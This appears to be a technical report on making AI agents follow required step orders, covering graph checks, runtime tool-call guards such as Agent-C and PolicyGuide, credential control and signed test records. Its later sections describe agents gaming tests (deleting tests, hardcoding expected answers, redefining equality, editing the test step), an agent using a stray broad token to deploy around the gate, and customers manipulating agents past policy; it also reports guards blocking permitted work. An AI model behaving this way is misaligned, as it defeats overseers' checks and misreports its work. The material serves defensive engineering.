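| Trace | Approved before the first deployment? | Result under the printed policy |
|---|---|---|
| Approve, Deploy, End | Yes | No violation |
| Deploy, Approve, End | No | No violation |
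| Deploy, End | No | No violation |
| Approve, Deploy, Deploy, End | Yes | Violation |

A graph with no approval step therefore passes, as long as no run can deploy twice. The policy also refers to approval as a tool, but in Agentproof's analysis a human node produces only the label for its type, so an approval at a human checkpoint would not match `tool:approve`.

The usual formula for precedence is a version of "not deploy until approve" that also accepts runs where neither happens. The grammar in Appendix B of the paper cannot express this directly, because it allows negation only in rules that forbid an event altogether, and its "until" takes two plain event names. The deployment policy needs an operator that refers to the past, or an equivalent, to have the meaning its name implies, although Xavier and colleagues say that none of their policies needs such an operator.

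As a workaround, a developer could attach a tag such as `not_deploy` to every event except a deployment and then write `not_deploy U tool:approve`, where U means "until". The printed automaton for U enters the violation state if a deployment comes before the approval. But after one approval it accepts everything, so that approval would cover all later deployments. The workaround also suits monitoring better than checking the graph, because the graph's nodes produce only tool names and type labels. The removal check is better for a human approval, since it at least requires some person before the deployment. A rule about testing needs the three-state automaton from the previous section, which none of Agentproof's printed forms reproduces.

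### Bugs that the shape of the graph does not show

Agentproof's structural checks use little more than nodes, edges and their types. To find out how many bugs such checks could catch, Chen and colleagues collected 861 reports from the public issue trackers of 13 open-source frameworks. They classified 783 as workflow bugs, which are faults in how the developer connected the steps and can be detected without running the program. About a quarter of these were visible in the topology alone. The rest depended on how the framework executes a step or combines data.

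For example, two parallel test jobs might both write to a field called "tests passed". In LangGraph, the developer can give the field a reducer, a rule for merging values written at the same time, without changing the graph's shape. Without a reducer, a pass may overwrite a failure or the run may crash, depending on the framework's settings.

The researchers' tool, APSIS, converts a workflow into a graph that includes these details, such as which inputs a step must have and how each shared field merges values. It then uses logical rules to check the graph for 12 kinds of fault. One is a field that two steps can write to at the same time but that has no merge rule. Another is a loop that a run cannot leave. The researchers illustrate the loop fault with an incident in which two agents passed work back and forth until the bill reached $47,000.

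To measure accuracy, the researchers took 135 reproducible bugs and paired each faulty workflow with its repaired version. APSIS found 84 per cent of the faulty workflows, and 91 per cent of its warnings were correct. The frameworks' own validators accepted all 135. Three LLMs asked to judge the workflows found 77 to 88 per cent of the bugs, but also reported faults in about half to two-thirds of the repaired versions. With only its structural rules, which use topology and declared data types, APSIS found 50 per cent of the bugs, and its other rules found 46 more.

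The 91 per cent figure depends on a test set in which half the workflows are faulty. APSIS wrongly flagged 8 per cent of the repaired workflows. If only one workflow in twenty had a bug of this kind and the same rates applied, about 36 per cent of the warnings would be correct. That would still be tolerable for a check that takes less than a second, but developers would have to read many false alarms.

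APSIS found 36 new bugs in more than 40 open-source projects outside the collection, which is better evidence of its practical value. The maintainers fixed 33 and confirmed the other 3. Several match errors from the previous section. In one project, a join consisted of two separate edges, so the next step ran twice. In another, a fixed edge and a router both fired. A workflow built with Microsoft's framework returned its final revision without sending it through the reviewer, the same mistake as the edge from Fix to Deploy.

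The 12 general rules cannot replace a company's own. None of them requires a test before a deployment, because that requirement comes from the company, so a developer would have to add it. In workflows from visual builders, one rule treats two human pauses in a row as a fault if no router separates them, but a company that requires two signatures on every payment would want both pauses.

### Diagrams that a model proposes

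The checks matter more when a model writes the graph. GraphFlow, a system Morris and colleagues are developing at the healthcare software company MedFlow, lets an agent draft a diagram, make limited edits or choose an existing one. The agent cannot add its own work to the shared library of approved automations. Under the published design, a diagram enters the library only after the software has parsed it, checked its structure and verified proofs about its steps.

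Each step can have a contract that states what must be true before it runs and what it guarantees afterwards. For every edge, the earlier step's guarantee must imply the later step's requirement. Suppose Deploy requires that the current code has passed its tests. Neither Edit nor Fix guarantees this, so a graph with an edge from either step to Deploy fails the check.

The proofs cover only diagrams without loops or parallel branches, so they don't cover the release graph, where a failed test leads back to Edit. The software also cannot prove anything about what a person, an outside system or a model will do, so it treats their results as assumptions and records them during the run. People remain responsible for the contracts. If nobody writes down that Deploy requires a test, the software can approve a diagram without one.

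The proof-checked library is still a design under development. Morris and colleagues report that 97.08 per cent of 8,728 runs at three clinics in 2025 completed, but those runs used an earlier prototype without contracts or proofs. The figure measures only whether the software created an order in the clinic's record system and provides no evidence about how well the admission checks would stop a model's faulty diagram.

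### What a check before the run can miss

A search can give wrong results if the graph it receives is inaccurate. In LangGraph workflows, Agentproof recognises a human node by the word "human" in its name. It therefore treats a real human checkpoint called "manager_approval" as an LLM node and raises a false alarm. It would also make the opposite, worse error of treating "humanize_reply", a node in which a model makes an email sound friendlier, as a human node.

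Xavier and colleagues plan to detect LangGraph's `interrupt_before` and `interrupt_after` markers instead. But LangChain recommends those markers only for debugging and tells developers to use the `interrupt` function for human review. Detecting that function requires analysing the code inside each node. Requiring developers to label human nodes would be more reliable, if they comply. The researchers' extraction recovered every node and edge in the 27 small test cases used to validate it, but its accuracy on ordinary projects is unknown.

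Static checks also treat every branch as possible. Suppose one router sends invoices above 1,000 euros to a manager and lets smaller ones skip approval. Both branches lead to a bookkeeping step, after which a second router sends invoices above 1,000 euros to the bank and pays the rest from petty cash. If a check deletes the manager's node and searches for a path to the bank transfer, it still finds one and warns that a transfer can skip approval. The warning is false if an invoice's amount always stays the same, but correct if a model can change the amount during bookkeeping. Xavier and colleagues did not measure how often such warnings are false. A developer can avoid this uncertainty by keeping the branches separate, so that only the manager's approval leads to the bank transfer.

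Some programs change the graph while it runs, for example by adding an agent to a team or altering which agent may follow another. A check of the original graph does not apply to the new one. Xavier and colleagues suggest either checking again after each change or forbidding changes during a run. When APSIS cannot determine an edge's destination in advance, it assumes the edge is unsafe. This favours safety, but a workflow with many jumps chosen at run time will produce many warnings.

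A graph can also change while a run is waiting for a person. One bug that APSIS found was in a LangGraph project that resumed saved runs in a graph with a different shape. The steps in a resumed run can then break a rule that both graphs satisfy. Suppose the old graph goes from Edit to Review to Test to Deploy, and a run pauses at Review. During the pause, a developer moves Test before Review, so the new graph goes from Edit to Test to Review to Deploy. In both graphs, every path to Deploy passes through Test. But when the reviewer approves, the program continues from Review in the new graph and deploys untested code. To prevent this, the developer can store the graph's version with each saved run and finish the run on that version, or restart the run from the beginning.

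## Blocking out-of-order tool calls at run time

When several tools share one node of a graph, as in the insurance example on LangChain's forum, no edge controls the order in which the model calls them. Developers can control the order with an enforcement layer, code that receives every tool call the model proposes and decides whether to run it. It also works for agents that have no graph.

### One proposed payment

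Suppose an agent that processes invoices proposes the call `pay(invoice=4471, amount=900)`. The enforcement layer first parses the call into a function name and input values, and refuses it if an input is missing or has the wrong type. It then looks up the run's history (the earlier calls with their inputs and results) and the relevant system state, such as the invoice's status in the accounting system. It needs both because a colleague may have cancelled the invoice after the history recorded a manager's approval, and the cancellation would appear only in the accounting system.

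The layer then checks whether adding the proposed call to the history would break a rule. If not, it runs the call and records the result. Otherwise, it blocks the call. It can then end the run, send the case to a person, or tell the model which prerequisite is missing and ask for another proposal.

The layer has to build the history from calls it ran itself, because a model can write "the invoice is approved" without asking anyone. It should also record whether each call succeeded, so that an approval request that timed out does not count as an approval. The layer needs to check payments one at a time, because if two payment calls arrive together, both may pass on the same unused approval and both payments go out.

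The reply on LangChain's forum recommends a check inside the tool, which is easy to write and covers every agent that uses the tool. But a company with fifty tools then has its rules spread across all of them, whereas a separate layer between the agent and its tools keeps the rules in one place.

### The rules in Agent-C

In December 2025, *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* introduced Agent-C, a system that checks a tool call while the model is still generating it. Developers write its rules with five predicates.

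| Predicate | What it requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Before | If the agent calls A, it must have called B earlier | A deployment needs an earlier test |
| After | If the agent calls A, it must call B later | A payment needs a later ledger entry |
| Seq | The agent must call A and then B | Every run must match an invoice and then file it |
| Forall | Every call to A must meet a condition | No payment may exceed 1,000 euros |
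| Exists | At least one call to A must meet a condition | Every run must notify the supplier |

Before expresses a precedence rule, and After expresses a response rule. Seq is stricter than Before, because a run in which neither call happens satisfies Before but breaks Seq. A rule can also set conditions on the calls' inputs, the outputs of earlier calls and system state. Agent-C reads system state through functions that the tools' developers supply.

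The researchers tested Agent-C on τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer-service conversations. In the benchmark's online shop, agents must confirm a customer's identity, by email or by name and postcode, before doing anything else. Agent-C's version of this rule lets the agent call `get_order_details` only after `find_user_id_by_email` has found a user, and only if the order exists and belongs to that user. Without the ownership condition, customers could confirm their own identity and then read a stranger's order.

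In one test, a customer asked to return a digital camera. An agent guarded by DynaGuard, a model that judges an agent's output against policies written in English, looked up the order and disclosed its details without identifying the customer. Agent-C blocked the lookup until the agent had identified the customer.

A second rule enforces the shop's policy of refunding only to the original payment method or an existing gift card. In the test, a customer who had paid by credit card insisted on a refund to PayPal, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 attempted it even though its prompt contained the policy. Agent-C's rule allows a refund only if the requested method matches the shop's record of the order or has an identifier containing "gift_card". With this rule in place, the agent declined the PayPal refund and passed the customer to a human.

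The printed rules do not match the English policies exactly. The first rule covers only the email lookup, so customers who identified themselves by name and postcode would need another rule. The second rule does not check that the gift card already belongs to the customer, so the refund tool has to check that.

Before also accepts any earlier call that meets its conditions, however old. A rule that requires only a test before deployment would therefore allow the path in the seven-node graph where Fix changes the code after Test. One approval would also satisfy the rule for two payments. To prevent this, a developer has to add conditions that tie the earlier call to the exact code version or payment.

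### The solver and the next proposal

Agent-C translates the rules and the trace, including the proposed call, into a logical formula. The solver Z3 then checks whether any values could make the formula true, which in effect means checking whether any continuation of the trace would satisfy all the rules. If a deployment is proposed before its test, Agent-C refuses it, because no later call can put the test before the deployment. If a rule requires a ledger entry after a payment, Agent-C allows the payment because the entry could still follow.

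When the model stops calling tools and writes its final message, Agent-C checks whether the run can end. If the ledger entry is still missing, the run ends with an error. The researchers prove that every run that ends normally has satisfied the rules, so a run that violates a response rule can't pass as a success. The money has still left the account when the run fails, as Schneider's result about monitors predicts.

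How Agent-C handles a rejected call depends on its access to the model. With an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, Agent-C can discard only the rejected call and make the model less likely to generate it again. This requires the full set of probabilities, which companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI do not expose, so for their models Agent-C sends the whole prompt again. After a fixed number of failed attempts, it substitutes a harmless call that records an error message, which the model reads at its next step.

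The researchers compared both methods on Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model. When only the rejected call was discarded, the model completed 42.1 per cent of ordinary retail tasks within the rules, against 36.5 per cent with repeated prompting, and generated about 40 per cent fewer tokens. Conformance was 100 per cent with both methods, but a weak model under a strict guard may still complete few tasks.

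Agent-C assumes that no other process changes the system state. In a real accounting system, a colleague could cancel an invoice between the check and the transfer. The payment service should therefore recheck the invoice's status in the transaction that releases the money.

### Results on retail and airline tasks

The evaluation used 115 ordinary retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. The researchers added 17 adversarial tasks in each area, in which the customer tries to obtain something the policy forbids, such as cancelling another person's order. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the customer. Conformance is the share of runs in which the agent followed the policies, and utility is the share in which it also completed the task.

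| Model | Conformance, unguarded | Conformance, Agent-C | Utility, unguarded | Utility, Agent-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.4% | 100% | 71.8% | 75.2% |
| GPT-5 | 83.7% | 100% | 66.1% | 70.6% |

The unguarded conformance figures match an average over ordinary and adversarial tasks, which hides a large difference between the two. Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed the policies in 93 per cent of ordinary retail runs but only 24 per cent of adversarial ones. On ordinary airline tasks, both models followed the policies in only about 70 per cent of runs, even though the simulated customers weren't trying to manipulate them.

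The utility figures in the table come from the paper's summary, but its detailed results give lower figures. Weighted by the number of tasks, the detailed results show an increase of about three percentage points for each model, from 66.1 to 69.3 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 61.0 to 64.3 per cent for GPT-5.

Across three open-weight Qwen3 models, average conformance was 37.8 per cent without a guard, 73.8 per cent with DynaGuard, 82.3 per cent with AgentSpec and 100 per cent with Agent-C. In AgentSpec, developers write rules with a trigger, a condition and a response. The Agent-C researchers wrote the AgentSpec rules themselves and report that these failed to enforce the restrictions on cancelling flights. AgentSpec's own developers might have written better rules, so the comparison is weaker evidence about AgentSpec than about Agent-C.

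The checks also took time. Qwen3-32B averaged 480 seconds per ordinary task with Agent-C, 409 with AgentSpec and 333 without a guard.

### What 100 per cent conformance means

Agent-C refuses every call that breaks its encoded rules. If conformance means obeying those same rules, a score of 100 per cent follows from the design, whichever model proposes the calls. In that case, the experiment confirms that the software works as proved, but it cannot show that the encoded rules match what the shop intended.

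Some conditions also depend on conversation, which a solver cannot interpret. The policies require a customer's explicit agreement before certain changes, so the researchers gave the agent a tool called `action_confirmed` that only records the agreement in the trace. If a customer writes "let me think about it" and the model calls `action_confirmed` anyway, the trace satisfies the rule. Likewise, a release rule that relied on a `tests_passed` tool could reach 100 per cent conformance without anyone running a test.

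The measure of harm depends less on the rules, because the researchers listed by hand the calls that would achieve the customer's forbidden goal in each adversarial task. Claude Sonnet 4.5 made those calls in 29 per cent of the adversarial retail runs with no guard and in none with Agent-C. This is good evidence that the rules cover the attacks the researchers thought of, although 17 tasks per area is a small sample.

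The researchers also asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to write the rules from the English policies. With Qwen3-8B on the retail tasks, the generated rules gave the same conformance and utility as the handwritten ones. The utility result is more informative because τ-bench has its own test of whether the agent completed the task. It suggests that the generated rules blocked no more useful work than the handwritten ones. A person would still have to compare the generated rules with the policy to find a missing rule.

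### Newer models and longer procedures

*POLICYGUIDE* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) tested two models from 2026, GPT 5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which are newer than the 2025 models GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. It ran each task four times on τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench. Without a guard, GPT 5.4 succeeded in 86.5 per cent of attempts at airline tasks where it had to prevent a forbidden change. It succeeded in all four attempts on 75 per cent of those tasks, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so on 96 per cent. The newer models still break the rules often enough to need a gate before a payment, though Claude Sonnet 4.6 does so much less often than GPT 5.4.

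These scores depend mainly on the final result, so a run can score well after skipping a step. To measure order directly, two of the researchers independently listed the steps that a telecom support agent must follow, then reconciled their lists. For example, the agent must diagnose a fault before trying to correct it and verify the repair at the end. Without a guard, GPT 5.4 reached the right result by the right procedure in 17.5 per cent of 160 runs. Among the runs with the right result, only 35 per cent followed every applicable step.

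PolicyGuide, the researchers' system, uses a second model, called the verifier, to track the agent's position in a graph. Before the tests, GPT 5.4 converted each area's policy into a graph, which the researchers checked by hand. The verifier runs before the agent answers each customer message. It starts from the saved position, judges whether the conversation satisfies each step, and stops at the first unsatisfied step. Ordinary code then saves the new position and adds a message to the agent's input explaining what to do next. The verifier accepts a fact about eligibility only if a tool result confirms it, but it accepts customers' statements about what they want.

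| Area | No guard | PolicyGuard | PolicyGuide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 46.0% | 58.0% | 62.0% |
| Retail | 59.6% | 60.5% | 61.4% |
| Telecom | 19.3% | 20.2% | 61.4% |

The table gives the share of tasks on which GPT 5.4 succeeded in all four attempts. PolicyGuard, an earlier system by the same researchers, checks only calls that change data. It barely raises the success rate in telecom, where an agent can make a mistake long before such a call, for example by telling a customer to reset a phone before diagnosing the fault. PolicyGuide also raised the share of telecom runs with both the right result and the right procedure to 56.2 per cent. Its gain in retail was not statistically significant.

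A model does not reliably follow a workflow graph just because it can read it. In another experiment, Kang and colleagues put the graph in the agent's prompt and removed the verifier. On a smaller set of retail tasks, the share of tasks with four successes fell from 57.5 per cent without any graph to 35 per cent. In telecom it rose from 25 to 32.5 per cent, while the full system achieved 67.5 per cent on the same tasks.

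PolicyGuide blocks only the first unauthorised change after each customer message, so an agent that ignores its guidance and immediately repeats the call will succeed. If the verifier fails, the run continues. In tests with manipulative airline customers, attacks succeeded in 8.7 per cent of attempts, down from 20 per cent without a guard. That reduction is useful for customer service, but the remaining rate is far too high for payments. Kang and colleagues advise against using PolicyGuide as the only control on high-stakes actions. A company could use a verifier for the conversation and a coded check for the payment.

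### Contracts that need no model to check them

*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* presented ContrAgent in September 2026, which checks agents without using a language model. Each rule is a contract with an assumption about the agent's environment and a guarantee about its behaviour. For example, a contract might assume that a policy service supplies valid authorisation data and guarantee that the agent issues refunds only within the authorised limit. If a refund goes wrong, the company can tell whether the service or the agent was at fault.

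ContrAgent builds contracts from simple tests of each event, such as whether the agent called a certain tool, whether an input matches a saved value, or how many payments the run has made. It compiles each contract into a policy automaton, described earlier. While the agent runs, the automaton blocks any call that would permanently violate the guarantee. It also blocks calls once an assumption has permanently failed, so the agent cannot keep issuing refunds without valid authorisation data. A pending obligation, such as a ledger entry after a payment, counts as a violation only if the session ends before it is met.

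A company can also use the same contracts to grade recorded runs, so it can test a new rule on last month's traces before enforcing it. On four benchmarks, the researchers report results competitive with those of model judges, trained classifiers and other guards, with a delay per call orders of magnitude shorter. The accuracy claim is modest. The clearer advantages are speed and repeatability, since the same trace and contract always give the same verdict, whereas a model judge's verdict may vary. As with Agent-C, the verdict can still be wrong if the contract leaves something out.

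### Two companies' accounts

Salesforce sells Agentforce, a platform for business agents. *Building Enterprise AI Agents That Are Both Autonomous and Reliable* (Mui) describes an early refund agent that asked a tester for proof of identity. The tester typed "my very valid and very verified email", and the agent accepted it and prepared the refund. Salesforce now runs the process as a graph. The run goes first to an identity node and can continue to authorisation only after a verification function returns success. Models still word the questions and handle unclear requests. The tester's trick fails because the decision to continue no longer depends on how a model interprets the message.

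American Express's *Improving Correctness in Agentic AI with Execution Guardrails* (2026) describes a similar check for agents without a fixed graph. In its example, an agent must verify a customer's identity, validate the account and get approval before making a transfer. A layer in front of the company's systems compares each request with the completed steps and the current state of the workflow. If the agent requests the transfer too early, the layer returns an error that identifies the missing step, and the agent can complete that step or pass the case on. The layer also limits repeated attempts. Teams can set these rules in a configuration file instead of writing new code for each workflow.

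Both accounts come from the companies themselves, and neither includes error rates or an outside test. Salesforce describes the design of a product it sells. American Express presents a design pattern and does not claim that the pattern already controls transfers. The accounts show that large companies have settled on the same remedy as the researchers, but not how often it works.

### What a fixed order costs

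Mui also reports that rigid decision trees fail when customers phrase requests in ways the developers did not anticipate. This is the main objection to enforcing an order, because a procedure that suits most cases may prevent an agent from dealing with an unusual one.

Planning tasks provide some evidence for the objection. *Analyzing Information Sharing and Coordination in Multi-Agent Planning* (2025) compared a fixed sequence of specialist agents with a system in which a model chose who worked next and could return to an earlier specialist. The model returned most often to the transport and hotel specialists, and its plans broke far fewer constraints in those two areas. Choosing a hotel can make an earlier choice of train unsuitable, and a fixed sequence leaves no chance to revise it.

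Guards can also block legitimate work. Kang and colleagues tested ToolGuard, which checks calls with fixed code, on the airline tasks. On tasks where the agent had to prevent a forbidden change, it raised GPT 5.4's success rate from 86.5 to 96.9 per cent. But on tasks that required a permitted change, the success rate fell from 43.3 to 21.2 per cent. In the Agent-C tests, DynaGuard similarly reduced Qwen3-32B's utility on ordinary retail tasks from 25.5 to 9.6 per cent.

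Utility counts only runs that complete the task and follow the rules. An unguarded run that completes a task but breaks a rule scores zero, while a guarded run that completes it within the rules scores one, so utility can rise even if the number of completed tasks stays the same. Agent-C's higher utility therefore shows that guarded agents completed more tasks properly, which is what a company wants, but not that the guard did not reduce speed or flexibility. On the airline tasks, Qwen3-32B had slightly higher utility with the looser AgentSpec rules (38.7 per cent) than with Agent-C (35.8 per cent).

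How much freedom the agent loses depends on how much of the process the developer fixes. A precedence rule that requires a test before deployment still lets the agent read files, change its plan and return to editing any number of times. A script that prescribes every step removes that freedom and may add little safety. By Kang and colleagues' count, 54 per cent of the requirements in the telecom policy prescribe an order of steps, compared with fewer than 5 per cent in each of the airline and retail policies. Most requirements in those two policies are prerequisites that code can check when the agent proposes a protected action.

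If the test service fails during an outage, the gate also blocks the release that would fix the outage. The company can provide a separate emergency path with its own approval and a record of who used it. This path weakens the normal rule, but without it engineers are likely to find their own way around the gate.

### Credentials and other routes to deployment

An enforcement layer can block only the calls it receives. Kang and colleagues prove a general version of this limit for an ideal verifier, one that never misjudges an action and can always block it. Such a verifier keeps every run within the procedure if and only if it checks every action at which a run could first depart from the procedure. PolicyGuide's protection does not meet this condition, because it does not stop an unauthorised call that the agent repeats immediately.

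A protected action needs complete mediation, meaning that every route to it passes through the gate. A developer who adds a check to each known route may forget one. It is more reliable to control the credential, the password, key or token that the hosting company or bank accepts as permission to act. If only the gate holds the deployment credential, every other route that needs it fails, including routes the developer never considered. An agent that also holds the credential can bypass the gate.

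Many coding agents have a shell, meaning an unrestricted command line. If an agent deploys through it, the enforcement layer receives only a request to run a command. Blocking commands that contain the word "deploy" does little, since the agent can write and run a script with another name. The developer should run the shell in an isolated environment that contains no production credentials and cannot reach the production servers.

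Tokens with broad permissions give agents a less obvious way around the release graph. Suppose an engineer creates a token for a script that updates the company's web addresses, and saves it in a file next to the program's source code. The hosting company does not limit tokens to one purpose, so this token can also deploy software and delete databases. Months later, an agent fixing a bug runs into an access error, finds the token while looking for a solution, and uses it. The agent changes the production system without going through the release graph, and no rule about the deploy tool applies. Restricting the token to web addresses would have prevented this, as would storing it where the agent could not read it.

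The agent must also be unable to change the gate. Software teams often keep the file that defines their tests and release steps in the same folder as the program. An agent that can edit that folder could change the test step to always report success, perhaps because a faulty test was blocking its work. The gate would still run before every deployment and hold the only credential, but the test would no longer check anything. The release system should therefore read these definitions from a copy that the agent cannot edit.

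In the invoice example, a separate payment service would hold the bank credential. The agent could request a payment, but the service would look up the approval itself and send the transfer only if it found one. The accounts department would also have to consider routes outside the software. For example, an agent that can send email could bypass the service by writing to a clerk who has online banking access and pays invoices on request.

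Developers can test for bypasses by trying to deploy from the agent's environment, using only the agent's files, tools and network access. They can also compare the hosting company's deployment log with the gate's records. A deployment that appears only in the hosting company's log bypassed the gate.

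## Tying a test result to the version that is deployed

A gate that holds the only deployment credential can still release untested code if the deploy step checks only that the run has visited the test node. That check shows that some version passed some tests, so the company still does not know whether the version being deployed passed the right ones. Binding means tying a result to one exact object so that it cannot be used for another.

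### What the record of a test must contain

Delivery systems identify a file by its hash, a short value computed from the contents, because the contents can change while the file name stays the same. Changing a single character produces a different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same hash when the hash function is a modern one. Git, the tool most teams use to store source code, identifies each saved version, called a commit, by its hash. A build then turns the commit into an artifact, the packaged program that the servers run. The artifact has its own hash, usually called a digest.

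| Item in the record | A mistake it catches |
|---|---|
| Commit | An agent corrected the code after the test |
| Artifact digest | The build service rebuilt the program with a newer library |
| Version of the test suite | The run used an old suite with no test for this bug |
| Environment | The tests ran on a different database version from the live service |
| Result | The run finished, but it failed or skipped some tests |
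| Time | The pass is six months old, and an outside service has changed since |
| Identity of the tester | The agent wrote the record itself |

Suppose an agent fixes a rounding error. Its commit is `a41f`, and the build produces an artifact with digest `7c09` (real hashes are much longer). The test service runs the suite on that artifact and signs a record of the pass. A reviewer then asks for a small correction, which produces commit `b8d2` and an artifact with digest `e530`, and the run proceeds to the deploy step. That step computes the digest of the file it is about to deploy and gets `e530`. The only signed pass is for `7c09`, so the deploy step blocks the deployment.

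The comparison works even in a graph with the faulty edge from Fix to Deploy. It also detects a substitution that no path check can, in which the company tests one build of a commit and then rebuilds it for release. The second build may differ because a library has changed in the meantime. The simplest remedy is to build once, then test and ship that same file.

The deploy step must also ship the exact file it checked. If it checks a file called `latest` and then tells the servers to fetch `latest`, another build may replace the file in between, so it should tell them to fetch `7c09`, the identifier of the file it checked.

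### Status checks and deployment rules on GitHub

GitHub, a service where companies store and review code, ties test results to commits. A developer or agent proposes a change in a pull request, and a status check reports whether the change meets some condition, such as passing the tests. The repository's owner can require a check to pass before anyone merges the change into a protected branch, usually the main version of the code. According to GitHub's *Troubleshooting required status checks*, the check must pass on the latest commit, even if it passed on an earlier one.

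However, the main branch may have changed since the test. Suppose an agent renames a function while a colleague adds a call to it under the old name. Each change passes its tests alone, but the merged program fails. GitHub's *About protected branches* describes a strict setting, which requires the pull request to include the current main branch before merging, and a loose one, which does not. A busy team can use a merge queue, which tests each change together with the changes ahead of it in the queue.

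A separate setting is needed to control who can report a test result. According to GitHub's *Status checks*, anyone with write permission to a repository can set the state of any status check. A coding agent often has write permission so that it can save its work, and it could mark the test check as successful without running the test. The owner can prevent this by naming one GitHub App, a registered piece of software, as the only accepted source of that check.

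GitHub also reports a skipped job as successful, and a job is normally skipped when a job it depends on fails. If a team requires only a final job called "ready", which runs after "test", a test failure causes "ready" to be skipped, and GitHub may allow the merge. To prevent this, the team can require the test job directly, or configure "ready" to run in every case and check the test's outcome. When a filter skips the entire workflow, however, the required check stays pending and blocks the merge.

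A second group of controls applies at deployment. GitHub's *Deployments and environments* describes protection rules for a named target, such as the production servers. A rule can limit which branches may deploy, impose a delay, consult an outside system or require a reviewer. The owner can list up to six reviewers, one of whom must approve, and can bar people from approving deployments they started themselves. In line with the earlier advice about credentials, GitHub withholds the target's stored credentials from the job until a reviewer approves.

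By default, administrators can bypass both the branch rules and the deployment rules. An agent using an administrator's token can do the same, so the company should turn off the bypass or give the agent an account without administrator rights.

### Signed records of each step

Status checks control which commit enters the main branch, but the servers run a built artifact. A build service can connect the two by issuing an attestation, which is a signed statement about an artifact. The industry specification SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) defines one kind of attestation, called provenance, which records who built the artifact, how, and from what source.

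SLSA has three levels of protection for builds. At Level 1 the provenance exists but may be unsigned, so it is easy to forge. At Level 2 a hosted build service signs it. At Level 3 the service must also keep the signing key away from the build steps that its users define. That requirement matters when an agent writes the build script, because a script that could read the key could sign false provenance for any artifact.

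Before deployment, a verifier checks the signature against a list of trusted builders and compares the digest in the record with the digest of the file. Under SLSA's *Build* guidance, the verifier then compares the source repository and the build's settings with expected values, and rejects any setting it does not recognise. SLSA calls for signed evidence even if a company configures permissions so that only the official build service can publish, because it describes such configurations as almost impossible to get right and keep right.

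An artifact that failed every test can still have valid provenance, so the release needs a separate attestation for the tests. The verification command in GitHub's *gh-attestation-verify* checks for provenance unless the user requests another type of statement. The in-toto framework for signed records of software production has a format for test results, with fields for the overall result, the configuration, and the names of the tests that passed, failed or gave warnings. A deployment system can then refuse artifacts that lack this record. GitHub's *Enforce admission policies with artifact attestations in Kubernetes using OPA Gatekeeper* (2025) announced a preview of such a control for Kubernetes, software that runs programs across many servers. The control's policies can require provenance, a list of components or a custom attestation.

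in-toto can also state how the steps must connect. The project owner writes and signs a layout, a file that lists the steps and the public keys of the people or services allowed to perform each one. Whoever performs a step signs a record, called a link, with the hashes of the files before and after it. At the end, a verifier checks the links against the layout.

In in-toto's *Layout Creation Example*, Alice owns the project, and Bob and Carl carry out its steps. Only Carl may sign for packaging. The rule `MATCH demo-project/* WITH PRODUCTS FROM update-version` requires the files he packages to match those the previous step produced, and `DISALLOW *` rejects any others. A layout for the release example could use the same kinds of rules.

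| Step | Whose signature counts | What the input files must match |
|---|---|---|
| Edit | The agent | No rule, since this is where the code originates |
| Test | The test service | The files that Edit produced |
| Build | The build service | The source files as Test left them |

If Fix changes a file after the test, the build's inputs no longer match the tested files and verification fails. The agent cannot repair the mismatch by signing a test record itself, because the layout accepts only the test service's key for that step. Matching hashes show that the test and the build used the same files, but not which ran first. Testing those files after the build would also satisfy the rule, which is harmless because the deploy step requires both records before it deploys anything.

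These rules compare files and signers, so they could accept a signed record of a failed test. The company must either have the test service sign only when a test passes or check the result separately. The layout can also be inadequate. According to in-toto's specification, an owner could write a layout that requires no code review, and in-toto would still enforce it.

### When the agent can change the tests

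An agent that cannot make a test pass might delete the test in the same commit as its fix. The test service would then run the remaining tests on the right artifact and sign an accurate record. Every hash would match and the gate would open, but the fault would still be there. SLSA's advice on verifying builds does not address this case because it assumes that the attacker cannot write to the source repository, whereas a coding agent writes to it as part of its job.

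*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measured how often agents exploit tests. It took coding tasks from two existing benchmarks and changed the tests to contradict the written specification. One version changed a single expected answer, for example requiring a function to return 3 where the specification implies 2. Another added a test that contradicted an existing one. Agents were told to give the specification priority, leave the tests unchanged and stop if they found a faulty test, so any pass counted as cheating.

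On tasks from SWE-bench, which uses real software projects, GPT-5 cheated in 76 per cent of cases with one altered answer and 54 per cent of cases with contradictory tests. On the smaller, single-file tasks from LiveCodeBench, the rate with one altered answer was 2.9 per cent. Some agents edited the tests. Others wrote code that checked for a test's input and returned the expected answer, or they redefined "equals" so that every comparison succeeded.

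These rates show how often agents cheat when a test is wrong or out of date, which is common enough in real projects. They do not predict how often an agent cheats on an ordinary bug, because an honest agent could not pass any of these tests. The models also date from 2025.

In June 2026, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported the same behaviour in a newer model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. As Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes, METR gives a model more than 100 coding tasks and estimates how long a task can be, measured in human working time, for the model to complete it in half of its attempts. METR counts exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a forbidden strategy as cheating. It detected cheating by Sol at a higher rate than by any other public model it had tested on the same agent software.

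| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated task length | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR considers none of these estimates a robust measurement. But the highest is more than twenty times the lowest, only because they differ in whether they count passes obtained by cheating. METR's staff looked for cheating before they scored the runs. A deployment gate that checks only the test result counts every such pass as a success, as in the bottom row.

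METR gives no figure for the rate of cheating in its post, and notes that prompts and the wording of tasks can affect it. OpenAI had the right to review the post before publication, but METR says it changed no conclusions as a result. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) also acknowledges "instances of the model cheating on tasks and fabricating research results", according to R&D World.

### Keeping the tests out of the agent's hands

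Stricter prompts can reduce cheating, but the size of the reduction varies by task. On LiveCodeBench tasks with contradictory tests, Zhong and colleagues reduced GPT-5's cheating rate from 92 to 1 per cent by replacing a loose prompt with a strict one. On the more realistic SWE-bench tasks, a similar change reduced it only from 66 to 54 per cent.

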